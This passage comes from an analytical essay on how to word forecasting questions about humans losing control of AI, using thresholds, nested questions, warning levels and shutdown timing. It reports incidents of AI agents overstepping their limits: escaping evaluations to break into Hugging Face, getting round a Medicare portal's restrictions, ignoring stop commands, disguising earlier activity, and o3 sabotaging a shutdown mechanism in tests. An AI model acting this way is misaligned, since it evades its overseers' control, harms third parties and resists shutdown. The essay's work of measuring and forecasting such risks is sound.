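An event could meet the threshold of 50 deaths while falling far short of the alternative threshold of $100 billion in damage. The $1 billion Manifold market counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 50 deaths would count as $500 million, or one two-hundredth of $100 billion. The panel most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponization by humans ranked lower. Some of these could involve a system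 that is hard to stop, but a criminal who uses an obedient AI to attack a hospital hasn't lost control of it. The 62% is a useful forecast of harm, but it is unknown how much of that probability involves loss of control.

Gruetzemacher describes another case in which an AI is easy to contain but does great damage. A rogue agent in a data centre writes malware that exploits many unknown software flaws and releases it onto the internet. The operators notice and terminate the agent with a single decision, but the malware could go on doing damage for weeks. Under Stix and colleagues' definition, the event would still be fairly persistent because the harmful process is hard to interrupt, even though the AI is gone. A question writer has to say whether containment means stopping the AI or stopping the harmful process.

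AI agents can also be hard to remove while doing little damage. Gruetzemacher imagines a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices. Together, they are difficult to eradicate. If they only slowed down people's laptops, a question with a $100 million damage threshold could stay at NO for years even though nobody could get rid of them.

Some wordings make this problem worse by favouring sudden disasters over the slow, persistent ones that a high bar is supposed to catch. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* counts only the damage that an AI system causes within three days. A swarm that stole $10 million a day for a year would take $3.65 billion, but never more than $30 million in any three-day period. The window does help tie damage to a single event.

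Adding exclusions doesn't reliably fix this. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* is about a million deaths, and it excludes deaths that result from human decisions with AI as a tool. That rules out the hospital attack, in which the AI was obedient. But the market also excludes incidents whose operators knew of the risks and ignored them. AI companies now publish long documents about the risks of their own models, so after almost any disaster someone could argue that the operator had known. A question writer who cares about how hard control is to regain should put that in the criteria directly, and use damage only as a second condition to exclude trivial cases.

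### Who would score the top band

The highest bar is human extinction, but nobody would be left to resolve a question that met it. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* resolves NO if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. Its creator confirmed in the comments that extinction should mean YES, but couldn't promise to resolve it that way.

This also spoils the incentives. Let q be the true chance of the event and p the probability a forecaster reports. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is normally

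q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when she reports the truth, p = q. If nobody can score a YES, the first term disappears and leaves (1 − q)p². This is smallest at p = 0, whether the true chance is 1% or 90%.

Some forecasters have noticed that extinction questions can reward low forecasts. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, a question that jzima (2017) wrote for Metaculus, stands at 1% and closes in January 2100. In a reply to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post on Metaculus forecasts of this kind, one commenter quoted a half-joking remark that the best strategy on such a question is to give the lowest possible probability. Another answered that the reward is worthless because the forecaster will almost certainly be dead by 2100, or the website gone. He put the chance that the points would ever matter at around one in 10,000, so even a slight concern for accuracy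 should outweigh them. This is convincing for 2100, but he conceded that the argument for cheating may have some force over shorter periods, which are the ones for which people most want AI forecasts.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, in which teams of accurate forecasters try to predict another team's median forecast. The teams get feedback within days, even on questions about extinction. Karger and colleagues advise treating such scores warily, as imperfect proxies for real-world accuracy.

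The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tried something similar, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the results. Among superforecasters, the fifth who best predicted other people's answers put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who predicted them worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who understand their opponents' arguments best give lower estimates. That may be true, but someone with an unusually high estimate who assumes that others agree with her will also predict their answers badly, even if she is right about extinction.

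Manifold's *If humanity survives this century* instead relies on a panel of experts in 2100 to estimate how likely survival had been, so traders must wait about 75 years for the result.

Supporters of a high bar can concede all this, because they don't need the top band. In the Bounded band, people survive, eventually switch the system off and assess the damage. Eight of Stix and colleagues' 12 scenarios are of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated the chance of a far worse event than most of these, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The survivors could resolve that question without much difficulty.

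The middle band still needs careful dates. Stix and colleagues point out that people can lose control gradually, which makes the loss hard to date, and that a minor event can grow into a major one. The criteria should specify whether an escape in one year counts if the agent only becomes expensive to remove in the next. The cost of a large incident may also take a year or more to establish, so a question about 2027 should probably not resolve NO before the end of 2028 if an incident from 2027 is still under investigation.

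## The case for graded thresholds and a panel of judges

Some question writers conclude that no single threshold is right. A question with a low threshold soon resolves YES and leaves forecasters nothing more to predict, while one with a high threshold can stay at NO through a series of alarming incidents. Question writers can instead ask several questions with rising thresholds, name a panel of people to decide what counts, or do both.

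*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, describes the usual dilemma. Question writers can leave a concept vague and accept that forecasters will predict slightly different things, or put a lot of work into a precise definition that other people may not use. One of the author's colleagues knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". The author prefers to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, an idea from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank.

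### Four nested questions

Questions about loss of control can usefully be nested, meaning that every event that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one. Meeting the higher threshold then can't be more likely than meeting the lower one.

The table shows four nested questions about 2027. All the probabilities are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | Probability | Chance that the year's worst incident stops at this step |
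|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system does something its operator did not permit | 97% | 77% |
| 2 | Step 1, and the system is still active 24 hours after the operator's first stop attempt | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | Step 2, and the operator cannot contain the system without outside help | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | Step 3, and nobody has contained the system 30 days after the first stop attempt | 2% | 2% |

The last column comes from subtracting each probability from the one above it. For example, 20% minus 8% leaves a 12% chance that some agent outlasts a stop attempt by a day but no operator needs outside help to deal with one. The column and the 3% chance that no system does anything unauthorized add up to 100%.

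Dividing is also useful:

P(step 3 given step 2) = P(step 3) / P(step 2) = 8% / 20% = 40%

So if at least one agent outlasts a stop attempt by a day, this forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that at least one such agent will be too much for its operator. (The 40% applies to the year as a whole. If ten agents get that far, the chance for any one of them could be much lower.)

Suppose a second forecaster gives 80% at step 2 and 8% at step 3. She expects stop attempts to fail regularly but thinks operators will nearly always cope by themselves in the end. If the only question were about outside help, the answers would not show how her view differs from the first forecaster's. She would probably spend a safety budget on better off-switches, while the first forecaster might spend it on emergency arrangements with cloud providers.

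Nesting also exposes mistakes. Suppose a prediction market prices step 3 at 8 cents and step 4 at 10 cents, for contracts that pay $1. A trader can buy YES on step 3 for 8 cents and NO on step 4 for 90 cents. At least one of the two must pay out, so she gets at least $1 for her 98 cents. Trades like hers should move the prices until step 4 no longer costs more than step 3.

Metaculus has no such traders. It lets question writers put related questions on one page, but it scores each one independently and doesn't require anyone to answer them all. If the people who answer step 4 are more pessimistic than those who answer step 3, the published median could be higher for step 4, even though step 4 sets the higher threshold and every individual forecaster is consistent.

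### How the steps can fail to nest

Without the repeated phrases "Step 1, and" and "Step 2, and", an incident could meet a higher step without meeting the lower ones. For example, if step 3 required only that the operator needed outside help, an incident in which a cloud provider had to cut off a company's agent after ten minutes would meet step 3 but not step 2.

Step 4 has a similar problem. If it required only that a system remain uncontained for 30 days, an agent that nobody noticed for a month would qualify, even though step 2 would resolve NO because nobody had tried to stop it.

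The definition of outside help can cause a worse failure. A natural definition is help without which the system would not have been contained, but no help meets that definition if nobody ever contains the system. A resolver who reads it literally could then answer NO at step 3 and YES at step 4 for the most serious incident. The wording in the table avoids this because the answer depends on whether the operator can contain the system alone, whether or not anyone else succeeds.

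Step 1 should also specify that ignoring a stop command counts as doing something the operator did not permit, even if the agent otherwise sticks to its assigned work. Without this clarification, such an agent could meet the later conditions but not the first.

All four questions should also use the same dates and standard of evidence. They should cover incidents in which the first unauthorized act takes place in 2027, and should leave late incidents enough time to reach step 4. Otherwise, the drop from step 3 to step 4 will partly reflect how late in the year incidents began. If step 1 requires published logs but step 3 accepts a newspaper report, an incident reported only in a newspaper could resolve step 3 YES and step 1 NO.

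Under the table's wording, the ten-minute rescue by the cloud provider counts only towards step 1, although some people would call it a loss of control. A separate question about outside help could cover such cases. Thresholds on a single measurement, such as one hour, one day and 30 days after the first stop attempt, nest without extra clauses, but they don't record who had to contain the AI.

The AI Security Institute's test runs show what the four steps add. If they had happened in 2027, they would have resolved step 1 YES and left the other three open, because the institute ended the runs so quickly. Someone who saw only one step might think either that humans had lost control of an AI system (from step 1) or that nothing had happened (from step 4).

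### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

Stix and colleagues' three bands are one existing graded scale, though they measure economic cost. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes another. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats, and cites Britain's terrorism threat levels as one of its models.

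They begin with seven indicators, or types of worrying behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized resource acquisition, pursuing the wrong goal competently, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. An "indication" is documented evidence that one of these has occurred. The levels depend on where indications appear and how they combine. In simplified form, they are:

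| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production (real-world use), or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system, or sporadic anomalies that become more frequent or sophisticated |
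| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with harm on a large scale |

In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. By itself, the experiment belongs at Level 1 because it took place in a controlled setting.

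The most important threshold is between Levels 3 and 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the difference depends on whether people can, in theory, reverse the situation. At Level 3 they can still intervene and correct course, while at Level 4 that ability "may start to break down". The original scale is stricter and reserves Level 4 for cases where people can't restore a system to a safe state "without destructive measures". A situation that is getting harder to reverse could therefore be at Level 4 under Verma's explanation but not under the original scale.

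Reversibility and the other conditions can also put the same incident at different levels. An agent that wipes a company's database and then stops when told has done measurable harm, which is a Level 4 condition, but regaining control of the agent was easy.

The levels had their first serious test that summer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on 6 August, applied them to the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, three break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity evaluations, and the AI Security Institute's test runs. It placed all of these incidents at Level 2, on the grounds that they had moved beyond the test environment and shared the same indicator, unauthorized resource acquisition.

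A careful reader of the scale could have chosen a different level. All the agents were taking part in evaluations, which suggests Level 1, although they reached real systems. But the think tank itself found three indicators in the AI Security Institute's most serious case: unauthorized resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, and three in a single case is one of the conditions for Level 4. The agent had also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which sounds like strategic concealment. It's unclear whether an incident must meet all the Level 4 conditions or only some.

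Level 4 would have been difficult to justify for runs that ended so quickly and did no known harm, but Level 3 is much harder to rule out. The think tank may have meant the levels to describe the general state of risk rather than a single case, but its stated reasons for choosing Level 2 don't explain why the Level 3 condition on indicators wasn't met.

This matters less when the levels are used as intended, to help policymakers decide when to step in. A minister who hears "Level 2" when she should perhaps have heard "Level 3" still knows that something is wrong. Someone who has to resolve a question YES or NO would have more trouble. The conditions also don't strictly nest, because a single sudden catastrophe could meet Level 5 without the pattern of earlier incidents that leads to Level 3.

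A question writer could make the questions nest by asking whether the Institute for Security and Technology will place any incident at "Level 3 or above" by a given date, and then asking the same about "Level 4 or above". Any incident that counts for the second question would also count for the first, regardless of the conditions for each level. But forecasters would be predicting the think tank's judgement, including whether it publishes one at all.

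### Letting a panel decide

Some conditions are very hard to settle without judgement. For example, to decide whether an operator needed outside help, someone has to read the evidence and form a view about what would have happened if nobody had helped, because no log records that.

Forecasters have tried giving this job to an existing organization. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one question depended on whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The resolver only has to read the evaluator's report, but the question could resolve NO just because nobody ran the right test.

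A resolution council is a person or group who settles a particular question. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, relies heavily on such a council, which would make subjective judgements on questions that no other source could settle. Many of the questions resolve to the council's "best estimate" of a number, such as the computing power used in the largest training run.

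A council can also give a probability as its answer. One question on the list is whether an AI will persuade a human to commit a crime that furthers the AI's own purposes. Proof might never emerge, so the list's suggested resolution is the council's probability that this has happened, if the platform allows it.

Letting a council resolve questions to a probability would soften the penalty for forecasting events that nobody can prove. A forecaster who gave 80% to such an event takes a Brier penalty of 0.64 if the question resolves NO by default. If a council instead resolves it at 70%, her penalty is (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.01. Her best strategy is to report the probability she expects the council to give, on average. If she thinks the council is well calibrated, that is the same as her own probability of the event.

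The council needs to know something that the forecasters didn't. The 2023 list also includes a question about how much of the risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover comes from the first training run of a given size. According to its notes, using a council for that question "feels like it defeats the point a bit", since the council wouldn't necessarily be better informed. A council that reads the logs of an incident after the forecasts close is much better placed to judge the outcome.

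Councils take a lot of work, and platforms use them sparingly. Metaculus tells question writers that it will reject any question likely to take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. Judging the AI Security Institute's 122 runs would take longer than that. Metaculus reserves councils for questions that it thinks could be among the top 1% by impact. It may also replace a member who is unavailable, so forecasters can't be sure who will judge a question about 2040.

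### What a panel's answer measures

A forecasting question can resolve on the share of a large panel that chooses a given answer, rather than on a small council's verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in 2025, in the first wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match at the end of 2030, as quoted in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

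The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that panelists would only be choosing the best match among three scenarios, and that a share of panelists isn't a probability. The institute now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The two numbers can be far apart. Let q be a forecaster's probability that an event happens, a the share of the panel that would recognize it if it did, and b the share that would wrongly report it if it didn't. The share she should expect on average is:

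expected share = qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose a forecaster gives a loss of control a 5% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 10% to say so if it doesn't. The share of the panel she expects to say it happened is therefore 4.5% plus 9.5%, or 14%. A newspaper that reported this as a 14% chance of losing control of AI would overstate her estimate nearly threefold.

It is also unclear whether she should answer with the average. One critic imagined someone who believes there is a 51% chance of progress so rapid that nobody could deny it, and a 49% chance of almost none. This person expects the share to be either 100% or close to zero. The average is about 51%, but the most likely result is 100%, so one person with these beliefs could reasonably answer 51% and another 100%.

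One of the report's authors defended the format because it lets the institute give panelists an incentive for accuracy on a question with no natural way to resolve. That is a real advantage, and the institute would keep it by asking whether *more than half* the panel will agree. The answer would be a probability, so the forecaster above could say 5%, provided she trusts the majority to be right. The drawback is that one or two panelists could swing a close vote.

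The options given to a panel matter too. According to the forum post, even the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence, so a panelist who expected very little progress had no good option. The report's author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Panelists reading the same paragraph thus disagreed about whether it described the present or a distant future. A panel judging loss of control would need an option for "no loss of control occurred", and its members would probably still disagree about the other options.

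In a wave that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026 as *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, panelists gave timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario. Timelines are easier to interpret than shares, but someone still has to decide when the scenario has arrived.

### Fewer forecasters and changing standards

Asking four questions instead of one takes more of everyone's time. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* warns that bundles of very similar questions cost more and can be dull to forecast. The Metaculus question on shutting down a power-seeking AI system had attracted only 12 forecasters by October 2024. Little would be lost if all 12 answered all four steps, but some would probably skip step 1 because the answer seems obvious, and others would skip step 4 because a YES seems remote, leaving a handful of forecasts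 on each. A platform could reduce the problem with a single form that collects all four probabilities and rejects any answer that gives a stricter threshold a higher probability than a looser one.

Four nested questions also aren't four independent tests of a forecaster. An agent that nobody can contain for a month would resolve all four YES, so someone who had given each a low probability would take four penalties for one mistake. A false report about that agent would corrupt all four answers.

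The problem with panels is that their standards can change. In 2023, most experts might have seen a model breaking into another company's servers as an obvious loss of control. By 2030, a panel that has read about dozens of such cases might call it a routine security failure. A forecaster with a question about 2030 therefore has to predict what the judges will consider routine, as well as the agents and the evidence. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology complained that analyses of that summer's incidents had been either very alarmist or far too dismissive, so even two panels chosen at that time could easily have disagreed.

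Question writers can limit this by having the panel judge past incidents and publish its verdicts and reasons before the question opens. Anyone who read the warning levels in July 2026 might have guessed that three indicators in a single case would mean at least Level 3. Since August, forecasters have known that the think tank applies its scale more leniently than that.

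## Failed shutdown and duration: when the clock starts and stops

Measuring duration seems to need much less judgement than asking a panel, but the resolver still has to decide when the clock starts and stops. One example is the question "Will an AI system still be active 24 hours after its operator tried to stop it?" The resolver doesn't have to decide what loss of control means or whether people could reverse the incident, and only has to find the time between two events. However, "active", "its operator" and "tried to stop it" can each point to several different times.

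A brief search in October 2026 found no published question that sets a length of time after an attempt to stop an AI. The closest was Metaculus' *Will a stock exchange halt trading for >24 hours* (2023), which asked about a halt before 2025 with a cause "widely attributed to AI". Its 73 forecasters put the chance near zero, and it resolved NO. The 24 hours measured how long the harm lasted, not how long the AI system kept running. An exchange could switch off a faulty trading system within a minute and stay closed for two days while it sorted out the trades. The Metaculus question about shutting down a power-seeking AI by 2050 sets no length of time after a stop attempt, because an attempted shutdown is enough for a YES.

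### Chat messages, kill commands and revoked credentials

The email-deleting agent that Krueger describes shows why "tried to stop it" needs a definition. Its user, Summer Yue, works on AI safety at Meta. She was running the agent on a Mac mini using OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool, and had told it to ask for confirmation before acting, but it began deleting her emails without asking. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her post of 23 February 2026, in which she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she sent repeated commands to stop and finally terminated the agent from the Mac mini.

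If a chat message counts as a stop attempt, several attempts failed and the agent kept running after the first, presumably for minutes. If only a command that ends the program counts, Yue made one attempt, which worked immediately.

There is a good argument for counting chat messages as shutdown attempts, because most people control their agents through chat. An agent that ignores "stop" is out of its user's control in the everyday sense. But a language model has to interpret a chat message, and people write ambiguous ones, like "hold on" or "that's enough for now". A kill command acts on the program from outside and doesn't depend on the model understanding or cooperating, so an agent that keeps running after a kill command is much stronger evidence of a problem than an agent that ignores a chat message.

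Revoking credentials (the passwords and keys that let an agent use other systems) can end the harm, but the agent may keep running. If a revocation starts the clock, the criteria should specify whether an agent that keeps trying to use its revoked credentials still counts as active.

The choice of which shutdown attempt starts the clock matters most for short thresholds. An operator who sees a chat message fail will normally try something stronger within minutes. That delay makes almost no difference under a 24-hour threshold, but it could change the answer under a 10-minute one.

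### Whether a software fault qualifies

Yue's agent may simply have malfunctioned. She said it lost her original instruction during context compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The OECD's entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), also treats it as a malfunction. Compaction explains why the agent stopped asking for confirmation, but doesn't by itself explain why it carried on after she told it to stop.

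Some people would exclude faults like this one, because programs without any AI have always been able to outlast attempts to stop them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, compares that attack to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after an experiment went wrong. The worm was very hard to get rid of even though it had no goals.

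Excluding faults makes a question harder to resolve, because the resolver then has to establish a motive. Manifold's 2024 market on resisting shutdown excluded them. According to a copy of its criteria on Mantic, even an OpenAI press release saying that a system had "resisted shutdown" might not have been enough if it left unclear whether the system had acted autonomously and taken concrete steps.

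A duration threshold offers a way round this, because it should filter out most plain faults. If an agent keeps running only because it missed a message, its operator can send another one, close the program or pull out the plug, so very few such faults should last a day. A fault could last longer if the operator isn't really trying, for example if someone types "stop" on Friday evening, goes home, and finds the agent still running on Monday. A question writer could count faults but require that the operator was still trying to stop the system when the N hours ran out. That would exclude the Friday case without anyone having to judge the agent's intent.

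### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. Investigators have dated the events of this incident in more detail than those of almost any other, so it is a good case for checking the wording of forecasting questions.

Most of the dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. The date of the last action in Hugging Face's systems comes from the company's timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. All times are UTC.

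| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic crashes the service, and OpenAI takes it offline, revokes credentials and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
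| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's servers for the first time |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action by the agents that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
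| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and finishes blocking new ExploitGym runs |

Time at large depends on which event starts the clock. The table measures it up to the last action that Hugging Face recovered:

| Clock starts when agents... | Time at large |
|---|---|
| reach the internet after the rebuild (8 July, 00:06) | 5.6 days |
| take the first action that Hugging Face recovered (9 July, 02:28) | 4.5 days |
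| extract the first data from Hugging Face (11 July, 04:38) | 2.4 days |
| first run their own commands on its servers (11 July, 16:07) | 1.9 days |

A question with a 24-hour threshold would resolve YES on every row. With a 48-hour threshold, it would resolve NO on the last row. With a 72-hour threshold, the answer would depend on whether the clock starts when the agents leave their test environment or when they enter someone else's systems. The wording "from the start of unauthorized activity" suggests the earlier moment, but a question writer thinking about a break-in might well mean the later one.

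Time after stop gives a very different answer, because OpenAI began stopping the runs more than six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't know about the attack, so the agents didn't outlast any attempt by the company to end it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

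A NO here should satisfy a forecaster who cares about failed shutdowns, but someone who wants to know whether AI agents can operate outside human control for days would consider it a serious false negative.

### Whether any stop attempt failed

A resolver looking for a failed stop attempt has four candidates to consider.

The earliest possible stop attempt is the clean-up of 5 and 6 July, when OpenAI took the service offline and revoked credentials. OpenAI was repairing a compromised service and approved the restart itself. An operator who stops a system and then launches it again hasn't failed to stop it, though it may have been unwise to try again so soon. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) dates the first agents in its data to about 21:00 on 7 July, three hours before agents reached the internet again. It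 reports that the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face were mostly new ones that OpenAI had started on purpose. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety research organization Redwood Research. If the clean-up did count as a failed stop attempt, even a 7-day threshold would give YES, because agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild and were still misbehaving two weeks later.

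Another possible stop attempt came around 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably killed them. The remaining agents carried on for almost 37 hours. If somebody at OpenAI had killed the first group to end the attack, a question with a 24-hour threshold would arguably resolve YES. This is very unlikely, because OpenAI says it detected the activity a week later, but it shows that the resolution can depend on whether a stop was deliberate, as the definition of a stop attempt requires.

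On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. This was clearly an attempt to stop them, but Hugging Face was the victim, not the operator. It did not know who the operator was, and three days later it wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the model behind the attack was still unknown. The lockout ended the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents themselves, which were running on OpenAI's machines. Wijk and colleagues quote one whose access had stopped working and which decided to wait until the service recovered. If a victim's attempt starts the clock, how the question resolves depends on whether "active" means active against the victim or active at all.

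It is safer to count only the operator's attempts to stop a system. Victims usually try to protect themselves rather than to end the whole system. Websites constantly block unwanted programs, and if anyone's attempt counted, each block would be a stop attempt. A system that a victim can't get rid of is still alarming, whoever owns it, so it is safer to cover victims in a separate question.

The remaining case is 19 July, when OpenAI started ending the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Its timeline records no agent that kept itself running after responders tried to end it. On the published evidence, no operator's stop attempt clearly failed. However, OpenAI's account of whether its shutdown worked is the only one, and Wijk and colleagues can't confirm it independently because their investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

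The 27 June alert is in some ways more troubling than any of these. Staff had linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept their improper access for another week, until their own traffic crashed the service. That week doesn't count as time after stop, because nobody tried to stop them. The criterion therefore favors careless operators, since an operator that never tries to stop its agents can never trigger a YES.

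### What counts as active

Even with the clock starting at 17:37 on 19 July, there are several times at which it could stop:

| What has to end | When it ended | Time after stop |
|---|---|---|
| The ExploitGym runs | Probably 19 or 20 July | Hours, or about a day |
| Programs that the agents had left running | First hours of 20 July | At least 6 hours |
| All work by the same family of models | Reported by 23 July | Up to about 4 days |
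| Every known version of those models | 29 July | 9 to 10 days |

Under the last row, a 7-day question would resolve YES, which is surely wrong. On 29 July, OpenAI found one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family handling a small amount of traffic, and shut it down. The checkpoint had kept running because nobody had noticed it, and OpenAI doesn't report that it was doing anything improper. The dates are also hard to reconcile, because OpenAI says that all work involving the model family was reported shut down by 23 July but that it stopped training and running the main model on 25 July.

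It is better to define activity by what a system does. A model that answers ordinary requests on a server isn't evading anyone, even if its operator meant to switch it off last week. "Active" could mean that the system is still taking actions its operator has not permitted, or running on machines where the operator has tried to shut it down.

The dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns about are a harder case. A copy that never runs does no harm, and because no resolver could prove that none exists, many incidents would never officially end if dormant copies counted. But if they were always ignored, a system could stay dormant for 25 hours, wait for its operator to relax, and then restart. The sensible compromise is to ignore a dormant copy unless it runs again, and then to measure the whole interval from the first stop attempt.

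The agents at OpenAI left behind access keys rather than a copy of themselves. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found the keys in a shared area and used them to regain administrator access. This hardly counts as the same *system* staying active for ten days, because OpenAI had started the second group separately. But a question about how long an *incident* lasted should probably include the second group's access.

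A restart should generally count as a failed shutdown if the AI system causes it, but not if the operator does. Otherwise, any company that fixed a problem and put its model back into service would seem to have failed to shut it down.

### Continuous or cumulative time

Suppose an agent escapes and runs for ten minutes a day. After 30 days, it has been active for five hours in total, but its operator has failed to stop it for a month. A question that required 24 hours of activity, whether cumulative or continuous, would resolve NO. The continuous version would also resolve NO for almost any agent that ever paused to wait for a reply. A question that required 24 hours of elapsed time, from the first attempt to stop the agent to its last activity, would resolve YES, and this measure is closest to what most people would want to know.

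A single late trace of activity can greatly increase the elapsed time. If an agent stops at once but a forgotten copy runs for one second six months later, the elapsed time is six months. Limiting gaps would help. For example, the criteria could treat an incident as over after seven days without any sign of activity, and any later activity as a new incident.

The attack on Hugging Face would pass a test like this easily. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day from 9 to 13 July:

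- 3,779 on 9 July
- 1,135 on 10 July
- 7,677 on 11 July
- 3,892 on 12 July
- 1,130 on 13 July

There was activity every day, but hardly any of it came from one agent running without a break. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, with new ones arriving as others finished. A question about "an AI system" should therefore say whether a group of agents that share information and continue each other's work counts as one system. If each agent counts separately, an attack could last for months without any agent being active for more than a day.

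One wording that deals with most of these cases is:

> The clock starts when an AI system's operator first tries to end all of the system's activity by closing its programs, cutting its connections or revoking its access. This question resolves YES if, more than N hours later, the system takes an action that the operator has not permitted, and the operator was still trying to stop the system when the N hours ran out. Agents that work together count as one system. Copies that the system starts count as part of it, but anything the operator starts after the first attempt does not.

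Under this wording, the email case and the attack on Hugging Face would both resolve NO with a 24-hour threshold. Some people will dislike that the wording leaves out chat messages. It still depends on operators to publish the two times.

### An agent nobody tried to stop

Measuring time at large doesn't require a stop attempt, but somebody has to know when the activity ended. That can be difficult, as a case in Australia shows. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines in an internal test. The portal at first blocked some of the information, and the agent got round the restrictions.

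OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, while investigating misbehaviour by its models. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 30 days after that. Australia's prime minister complained about the total delay of 84 days, and the figure soon appeared in headlines and summaries.

The 54 days measure how long OpenAI took to notice, and the 84 days measure how long Services Australia waited to hear about it. None of these figures measures how long the agent was at large, and it might have finished within minutes. A hurried resolver applying a 30-day threshold could easily see "84 days" in a news story and answer YES.

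The agent also wrote files to an internal server. If they stayed there all summer, someone could argue that part of the system was still present, but a file that does nothing is not an active agent. Time after stop doesn't help either, because the portal's refusal was not a stop attempt by the operator, and there was probably nothing left to stop by the time OpenAI knew what had happened. A question that closed on 31 July would have resolved NO by default before OpenAI had noticed anything.

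### Choosing N

The threshold N should at least be long enough to exclude slow but successful shutdowns. ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents, and an operator running that many may need hours to find everything it wants to switch off. Programs the agents had left behind were still running more than six hours after OpenAI began the shutdown. A one-hour threshold would therefore mostly measure how well organized a company's systems are, so 24 hours is more reasonable.

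Some people would prefer a threshold of seven days, to be sure that control was hard to regain. Whether any incident is likely to last that long depends on something we can't learn from a typical incident.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all incidents end within 12 hours of the first stop attempt. Write S(t) for the share still active after t hours. One possibility is an exponential distribution:

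S(t) = 2^(−t/12)

Another is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few incidents last far longer than the rest:

S(t) = 12 / (12 + t)

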